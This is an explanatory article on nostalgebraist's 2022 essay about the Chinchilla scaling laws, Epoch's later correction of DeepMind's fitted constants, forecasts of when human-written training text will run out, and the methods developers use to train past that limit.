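# nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications": the data-limit argument and the dispute over publishing it

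## What did the Chinchilla result show, and why did it suggest a shortage of data?

*chinchilla's wild implications* is an essay about how developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted it on 31 July 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that the laboratory DeepMind had presented that March. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks the essay 24th of the 168 posts on the ballot, out of 5,330 published on LessWrong that year.

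Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have described the argument twice. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives its conclusion that training data would soon become a bottleneck for larger language models. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) adds that nostalgebraist used a formula from DeepMind's paper to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data. Both second-hand accounts leave out the steps between the formula and the conclusion, but DeepMind's paper has the numbers needed to work through them.

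### Size, text and compute

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5% (e⁻²).

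The compute needed to train a language model depends mainly on its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it processes, D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that processing one token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the size of the model has to halve the number of training tokens.

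Kaplan's team, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to know which split of the budget gives the lowest loss. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws, which appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes. The best model size grew roughly as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times as large but trained on only about twice as much text, and the team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

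On that view, the supply of text was a minor worry, since a thousandfold increase in compute would require only six or seven times as many tokens. Developers accordingly made models larger without training them on more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

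In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues extended their curves far beyond their experiments and found that two of them crossed at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Past that point, the compute trend predicted a lower loss than the amount of training text would allow. They concluded that their laws had to break down at or before the crossing, and guessed that it might mark the best performance this kind of model could reach.

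### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied the same question with larger experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first method, the team trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and then found which run reached the lowest loss for any given amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model too small for its budget runs out of capacity, and one too large sees too little text, so at each budget the loss falls and then rises as model size increases, and the best size is at the lowest point. In the third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

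All three methods gave roughly the same rule. In the first, the best model size and amount of text both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. The second gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text, and the third gave 0.46 and 0.54. A developer who doubles the model's size should also double the text, and one with ten times the compute should increase both by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with the 2020 result to how Kaplan's team scheduled training. Training programs make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model on a preset schedule, and a run does best when the schedule ends at about the same time as the text. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for every model and relied on losses measured partway through. Those losses were higher than a properly planned short run would have reached, which distorted the estimate of how fast the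 need for text grows. The 2020 models were also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's team found that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Then they tested the rule. They calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The approximation 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the budgets were roughly equal.

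Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

The comparison wasn't perfectly clean, because DeepMind had also switched to a different optimiser (the routine that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a side test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new setup beat the old one with no change in size or text, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably comes from these changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also concede that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. But the 400 smaller runs support the same conclusion, and Chinchilla's lead on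 the benchmarks is wide.

The worry about data follows from the rule of equal scaling. By the first method, a 280-billion-parameter model like Gopher should have had 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times what it got. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion. Developers who buy more chips to train larger models must therefore also find more text. DeepMind's team wrote that these amounts were "far beyond what is currently used to train large models" and called for more work on collecting datasets. The paper thus already contained part of nostalgebraist's conclusion.

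### The formula and what it implied

The third method's formula makes it possible to put a number on how much a given model suffers from a lack of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since a sentence can usually go on in several ways. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

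Hoffmann and colleagues report E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion training tokens (D), the size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, giving a predicted loss of 1.993. Too little text therefore accounted for nearly five sixths of the loss that could in principle be removed. Doubling the model's size would have reduced the loss by about 0.011, while doubling the text would have reduced it by about 0.044.

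For Chinchilla, the size term rises by 0.031 to 0.083 because the model is smaller, and the data term falls by 0.088 to 0.163 because it was trained on more text. The total is 1.937.

The same constants also imply that no model of any size could have matched Chinchilla on the amount of text developers were then using, though this result depends on an error. If N grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and with Gopher's 300 billion tokens the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, still slightly worse than Chinchilla's. If it were correct, this would be very strong evidence that data was the constraint.

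### Epoch's correction

The published constants don't fit DeepMind's own results well, as Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 when they tried to reproduce the third method. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot on a chart in the paper, and its loss from the dot's colour, then refitted the formula to 240 of the runs.

DeepMind's team made two mistakes. The first was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 in their files to 0.28 in the paper. Because the formula raises numbers in the hundreds of billions to this power, the change inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The second was averaging the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the program searching for the best constants stop too early. DeepMind's researchers have confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they reported such narrow margins of error, which would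 have required some 600,000 training runs.

The new fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it changes the worked example as follows.

| Constants | Model | Floor (E) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| As published in 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
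| Corrected in 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher's predicted loss hardly changes, but about 0.12 of the loss that was attributed to missing text under the old constants is now part of the floor, which no developer can remove. Gopher's data term falls by almost half, while its size term stays the same.

An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would also no longer do worse than Chinchilla. Its loss would now be 1.949, compared with Chinchilla's 1.974. Undoing the rounding alone is enough to reverse the order, though only just (1.914 against 1.921).

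The corrected constants also resolve an inconsistency in the DeepMind paper. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger must be trained on about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent, so at the best split α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants make the first product 0.028 and the second 0.046. By that formula, DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more text, at roughly 70 tokens per parameter by Epoch's calculation. With the corrected constants, the products are 0.028 and 0.027, so Chinchilla is almost exactly at the optimum, and the third method gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two do.

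The size of the supposed shortage depends on which method is used. In DeepMind's projections, a trillion-parameter model needs 21.2 trillion tokens by the first method and 94.1 trillion by the third. Anyone who relied on the third method would have expected the text to run out much sooner.

### What is left of the argument

Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's essay among the works that relied on the faulty constants, along with several of Epoch's own. The correction weakens the illustration more than the conclusion. Gopher was still short of text. Its data term is 2.6 times its size term, down from 4.8 times with the old constants, and doubling its text would still have helped nearly three times as much as doubling its parameters.

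For Chinchilla, by contrast, the corrected formula's two terms are about equal, so doubling the model would help about as much as doubling the text. Under that formula, data isn't the main limit on a well-balanced model. It becomes the limit only if developers can keep adding compute but can't add text at the same pace. That part of the argument doesn't depend on the faulty constants, because the first two methods don't use them and still lead to scaling model size and text equally.

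Equal scaling has held up reasonably well since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same models. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

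*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's original runs well but is "not a great predictive model" outside the range used to fit it. The figures for models with one or ten trillion parameters are extrapolated from experiments that stopped at about 16 billion, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

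The demand for training text is also larger than DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less per answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla, which is the same size.

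D in the formula is the number of tokens a model processes, and the fit doesn't depend on how many exist. DeepMind's analysis also assumes that nearly all of the text is new to the model, so it leaves open how much a model gains from training on the same text again. The result implies that larger models need more text, but predicting that the text will run out also requires an estimate of the supply, which Villalobos and colleagues made a few months after nostalgebraist's essay.

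## When was human-written text forecast to run out, and has it?

To predict when text will run out, a forecaster estimates how much usable text exists and how fast training sets are growing, then finds the year when training sets would need all the available text. nostalgebraist supplied an early estimate of the stock. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch, describes the essay as concluding that there wasn't enough high-quality text for a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. If training data has to grow in proportion to model size, that limit is about 2.2 trillion tokens. The Epoch team then modelled how supply and demand would grow, which let them forecast when text would run out.

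### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which the largest language datasets had been doubling about every 16 months and had reached 2 trillion words by October 2022. The second applied the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of how much compute developers could afford.

To estimate supply, the team separated high-quality text from text in general. They had no direct measure of quality, so they looked at what developers already used, which was mostly books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages. They then estimated the size of three of these sources. The web held about 114 million scientific articles in English in 2014 and perhaps 170 million by 2022, or about a trillion words at 6,000 words each. Similar calculations gave 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words for digitised books and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion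 for public code. The team assumed that the three sources would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, which gave a total of 9 trillion words (90% interval: 4.6 to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens.

The amount of text of any quality was much harder to estimate. Five methods, from counting indexed websites to estimating all recorded speech, gave a combined range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. The team trusted the top of that range least. They thought that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, but that reaching 10,000 trillion would require humanity to record practically all its messages, phone calls and video meetings.

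Both stocks were growing by single-digit percentages a year and training sets by more than 50%, so training sets would eventually catch up. To use up the high-quality text, they would have to grow from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words, a little over two doublings, and simple arithmetic puts that in 2025. The team's simulation of the historical trend gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025, and the compute-based projection gave a slightly earlier date. For low-quality text, the median was 2032 using the historical trend and 2040 using the compute-based projection. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that high-quality language data would run out before 2026 and that this "might slow down ML progress."

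They also listed ways in which they could be wrong. One was that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources.

### Why the date moved

Developers did learn this, and it accounts for much of the difference between the first forecast and the second. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the same paper, put the stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date.

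The old estimate assumed that about half of any good dataset must come from curated sources like books and papers. Research in 2023 found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, and the web is far larger, so the estimate of high-quality text rose from about 10 trillion to about 50 trillion tokens. Other experiments that year found that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, so the team multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, close to the new central figure.

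The 2024 version also has a better measurement of the web's size. The team took 100 words with known frequencies in ordinary web text, checked how many results Google reported for each, and used those counts to estimate the size of Google's index. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, several times as many as in Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use.

A thirtyfold increase in the stock delayed the forecast date by only about four years because demand was growing exponentially. In a later report, Epoch put the growth of frontier training sets at 2.7 times a year. At that rate, tripling the supply delays the point when demand exceeds it by about thirteen months, so the forecast is less sensitive to errors in the stock estimate than its wide interval suggests. Adding social media posts and private messages might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos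 and colleagues calculated that this would postpone the bottleneck by only a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use such text anyway, because of privacy law and because rival companies each hold a part of it.

How developers choose to train matters about as much. With the compute-optimal split, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the team expected in 2028. (The approximation 6ND, at 20 tokens per parameter, gives roughly half that, close enough for such a rough estimate.) But companies often train on more text than is compute-optimal, and Meta used about ten times as much for Llama 3 70B. If developers routinely used five times the compute-optimal amount, the stock would last until 2027. At a hundred times, which could be most profitable under some assumptions about demand, it would last only until 2025.

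### The shortage in debates about AI timelines

People also cited the prospect of running out of text in arguments about when AI might do most intellectual work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic and a Believer. The Skeptic expects good text to run out in 2024 and estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, that would require 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist, and the Skeptic thinks no one-off improvement can close that gap.

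The 100,000-fold shortfall depends heavily on the early estimates of supply. A compute-optimal run of 10³⁵ operations would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so a shortfall that large implies a stock of only 6 trillion. With Epoch's later estimate of 300 trillion, the shortfall is about 2,000-fold, which is still enormous. The 10³⁵ figure is more doubtful than the supply estimates because it is extrapolated from existing models across many orders of magnitude.

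The Believer mostly accepts that text is limited and argues that models can train on synthetic data they produce themselves. Judging an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts can learn from that one success. Patel says nearly all the researchers he talked to at big laboratories were confident about this but wouldn't give details. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told him his guess was that the data constraint "will not be a blocker." The Skeptic wants published evidence, of which there was little in 2023, rather than the confidence of people with a financial stake. Patel put the probability that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level general AI by 2040 at 70%, and the probability that the Skeptic was right at 30%. But he agreed with the Skeptic that the outlook was bad if synthetic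 data failed.

In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov considered how much text future training would need. He took a run of 7 × 10²⁷ operations, which he expected the one-gigawatt training systems of late 2026 to make possible. The compute for a run is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, C = 360N², so the run would train a model of 4.4 trillion parameters on 260 trillion tokens, nearly all of Epoch's estimated stock.

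Nesov used 60 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20 because small differences in the scaling exponents add up over a large range of compute. DeepMind's experiments went up to about 3 × 10²¹ operations. If the best amount of text grows exactly as C^0.50, where C is the number of operations, the ratio stays at 20. If it grows as C^0.54, the ratio grows as C^0.08 and reaches 64 by 7 × 10²⁷ operations. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 implied a ratio of 56 at that scale. Measurements by the Chinese company DeepSeek implied that the ratio would fall to about 12 at 4 × 10²⁵ operations, while results from the start-up Imbue implied 154 at the same scale. Nesov concluded that the best ratio for very large runs could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

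Demand for text varies less than the ratio does, because the number of tokens needed for a fixed compute budget grows only with the square root of the ratio. Nesov's run would need about 150 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 and 480 trillion at 200. He noticed that the curves of loss against model size seem to flatten at larger budgets, so a developer who is somewhat short of text may lose little. He estimated that if developers could find 100 trillion useful tokens and repeat them twenty times, they would have enough for about 10,000 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

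### Training sets since 2023

Companies that release their models for download often publish how much text they trained them on. The table below draws on Epoch AI's list of training sets up to August 2025, *Kimi K2* (2025) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The figure for DeepSeek's V4 comes from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The last column compares each figure with Epoch's 2024 estimate of the stock of human-written text.

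| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 5% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 | 5% |
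| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu | August 2025 | 23 | 8% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | February 2026 | 17 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 | 11% |

These totals can include repeated text, text written by models and, for Llama 4, images and video, so the amount of distinct human writing is probably lower.

The ceiling that Villalobos and colleagues attribute to nostalgebraist was much too low. In July 2024 Meta released a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as Chinchilla. Meta trained it on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many per parameter as Chinchilla.

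Epoch's 2022 forecast underestimated the stock of high-quality text. It put the stock at 11 trillion tokens, with a median exhaustion date of mid-2024. Its projection of demand was about right, since Llama 3's training set passed 11 trillion tokens in April 2024. But within a year, Alibaba had trained on more than three times that estimate.

The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because its range of dates has only just begun. No developer in the table has used more than an eighth of the central estimate, or much more than a third of the low one. Training sets have also grown more slowly than the trend of 2.7 times a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest would have reached about 110 trillion by April 2026 and nearly 300 trillion a year later. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is less than a third of the April 2026 figure, and slightly less than Alibaba used a year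 before.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundredth of the compute at which a compute-optimal model would use the whole stock of human-written text, and a fourteenth of the run Nesov had in mind for late 2026. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch estimates, compute would increase a hundredfold in just under three years, so a date around 2028 is still plausible by this measure too.

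These figures leave out most of the leading models. Epoch's list has no Claude or Gemini model, and its figure for GPT-4 is an estimate, because OpenAI didn't publish one. The list also gives 150 trillion tokens, half of the estimated stock, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. That looks like another estimate, and it is weak evidence, since the list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day. Open developers don't always publish a number either. Moonshot didn't disclose the training data for its next model at its launch in 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A closed laboratory could have trained on well over 100 trillion tokens without outsiders knowing.

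### Scarcity without a slowdown

Good text can become scarce before anyone has used all of it, and there are some signs that it has. Epoch's 300 trillion tokens include an allowance for repetition. Training sets of 33 to 36 trillion tokens look large next to the 50 trillion or so of distinct high-quality text. For V4, DeepSeek concentrated on multilingual text, scientific papers and technical reports, and filtered out mass-produced web pages, as one would expect of a developer that had already used the text that was easy to get. But the levelling-off in the table could also come from limited chip budgets, or from companies spending more of their compute on later stages of training. DeepSeek describes its sources only as public internet data and licensed data, so its account doesn't show which explanation is right.

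Epoch AI has moved towards expecting scarcity soon but little harm from it. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, it kept its estimate of the text stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and said public text could plausibly run out before 2027. It also predicted that data as a whole would last to 2030, because images and video might enlarge the supply tenfold or more and models could generate further material. The ten newest entries in its *Data Insights*, the latest dated 3 December 2026, do not revise the text estimate.

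Whether a shortage would slow progress was a separate question, and the forecasters differed on it. "There is a serious bottleneck here," Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's co-authors, said in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* in June 2024. He warned that developers who reached it could no longer scale up their models efficiently. The paper itself was more optimistic. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even with a fixed supply of text, developers could keep enlarging their models and get the equivalent of up to a hundred times more compute-optimal scaling before the gains levelled off. They also expected new techniques to arrive as more money went into the problem.

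So far there is no sign of the slowdown. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the first models trained at larger scale than GPT-4 were improving on benchmarks about as fast as expected from their compute. Patel's Skeptic had thought AI would need 10³⁵ operations to write a scientific paper. As of August 2026, the largest known training run was about 200 million times smaller than that. By then, Epoch AI counted 6% of new mathematics preprints as crediting AI with a substantial research contribution.

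## How have developers trained past the supply of new text?

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again, change the training method so that a model learns more from each document, have models write extra text, or train on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers have mostly tested these approaches separately and on small models, while companies combine them.

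### Repeating the same text

DeepMind's scaling formula treats every training token as new. To measure how much repeated text helps, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In one set of runs, they kept model size and compute fixed and varied the amount of distinct text, so models with less text repeated it more often. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

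The team then adapted the formula. They replaced D, the number of tokens processed, with the effective data D′, the amount of new text that would have been worth as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15 from experiments. When R is small, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), so unlimited repetition is worth at most about 16 times the original stock.

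Epoch's rough figure for distinct high-quality text, 50 trillion tokens, gives the following example.

| Passes over the text | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Value of the last pass, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 200 | 186 | 85% |
| 16 | 800 | 524 | 38% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 744 | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 800 | 0% |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to four passes, but the returns fade quickly after about 16. Epoch's allowance of a factor of two to five for repetition corresponds to two to six passes. Nesov's twenty passes over 100 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 1,180 trillion new tokens, not 2,000 trillion. All these figures require extrapolating the formula a long way, since 50 trillion tokens is over 1,100 times the 44 billion that the 8.7-billion-parameter model repeated.

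The formula is also known to miss that too much repetition can make a model worse. It only allows the benefit to level off. Some of the team's models, such as those that went over their text 44 times, got worse partway through training because they were overfitting, or memorising the training text at the expense of patterns that hold for other text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this damage in hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. For each run, they calculated the loss the model would have reached if every repeated token had been new, then compared it with the actual loss. The difference grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to DeepMind's:

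L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Each additional pass over the data lowers the third term and raises the last, so after enough passes another one makes the model worse. P measures how strongly a given training method overfits.

For a developer with spare compute and no more text, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting more of the compute into extra passes than into a bigger model, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a bigger model and fewer passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Muennighoff's earlier formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, and Lovelace's gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace's team trained both models, and the bigger one reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller. But Muennighoff's team had tested its own advice with over 400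 times as much compute, and its model beat a somewhat larger one trained for fewer passes. It is still unclear which advice suits a frontier model.

### Training methods for scarce text

Overfitting depends on the training method as well as the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens to make it practical to train models far larger than Chinchilla's rule recommends for that much text. With the usual settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

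The main fix was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but Kim's team found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43 as model size approached infinity.

Ensembles did better still. The team trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and text order, and combined their predictions. Three models together beat the 3.43 limit, and with tuned settings the limit for a very large ensemble was 3.27. The team estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of large models and large ensembles.

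That figure compares two theoretical limits that assume unlimited compute. A developer can get some of the benefit with less compute by training one model to imitate the ensemble. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

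Lovelace found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, which helps explain why weight decay matters so much.

It also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models. Ordinary language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, so its task changes each time it trains on the same document. Researchers reported in 2025 that diffusion models handled repeated text better than ordinary ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million distinct tokens, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With higher weight decay for both, the diffusion loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion figure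 is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two are about level.

Hiding tokens can still help an ordinary model a little. Xu's team trained models on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. It needs more compute per step, so it makes sense only if text is scarcer than compute.

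Xu and colleagues also found that under repeated training, the loss from having too little text grows with model size, whereas in DeepMind's formula it is the same for models of every size. Their finding makes the shortage look worse, because it means the largest models have the most to gain from additional text.

These experiments were all far smaller than frontier training runs. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 165,000 times as many as Kim's team used in its main experiments. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist with larger datasets, but they are extrapolating from small ones.

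### Text written by models

Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 directly compares repeating text with rewriting it. The company had a model rephrase encyclopaedic passages in different styles while keeping the facts, then trained an early version of K2 on the results. This version correctly answered 23.8% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original text. It scored 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites.

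Rewording evidently helps a model absorb facts, but it doesn't supply new ones. It can also introduce errors. In K2's actual training, Moonshot rephrased each source at most twice.

Critics of synthetic data often point to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and errors built up over the generations. But when they kept 10% of the original human text in the training data, the damage was minor.

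*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that loss rose when each generation's synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. Developers who rephrase documents and keep their human-written collections are adding to their data. Kim's team even found that a model trained to imitate another of the same size reached a lower loss than its teacher.

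These experiments show that synthetic text can be safe and useful in moderation, but not how far it can extend a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, take it as obvious that the big laboratories use synthetic data widely. They didn't test whether it can keep enlarging a dataset without harming the model, but they consider the question crucial because curation can only improve a fixed collection so much.

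### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem or a coding task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns from the checker's results, developers can generate many attempts without collecting more human writing. The same training teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which takes more compute each time someone uses the model.

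Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how much models can improve this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table gives losses and capability scores from his article, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

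| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, but the pattern within each company is clear. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its underlying model was hardly better at predicting text. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can't be separated in this table, because o1 and o3 had both.

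In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, as it had before. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit the second speedup to coding agents that help with AI research, and the two companies' trends aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

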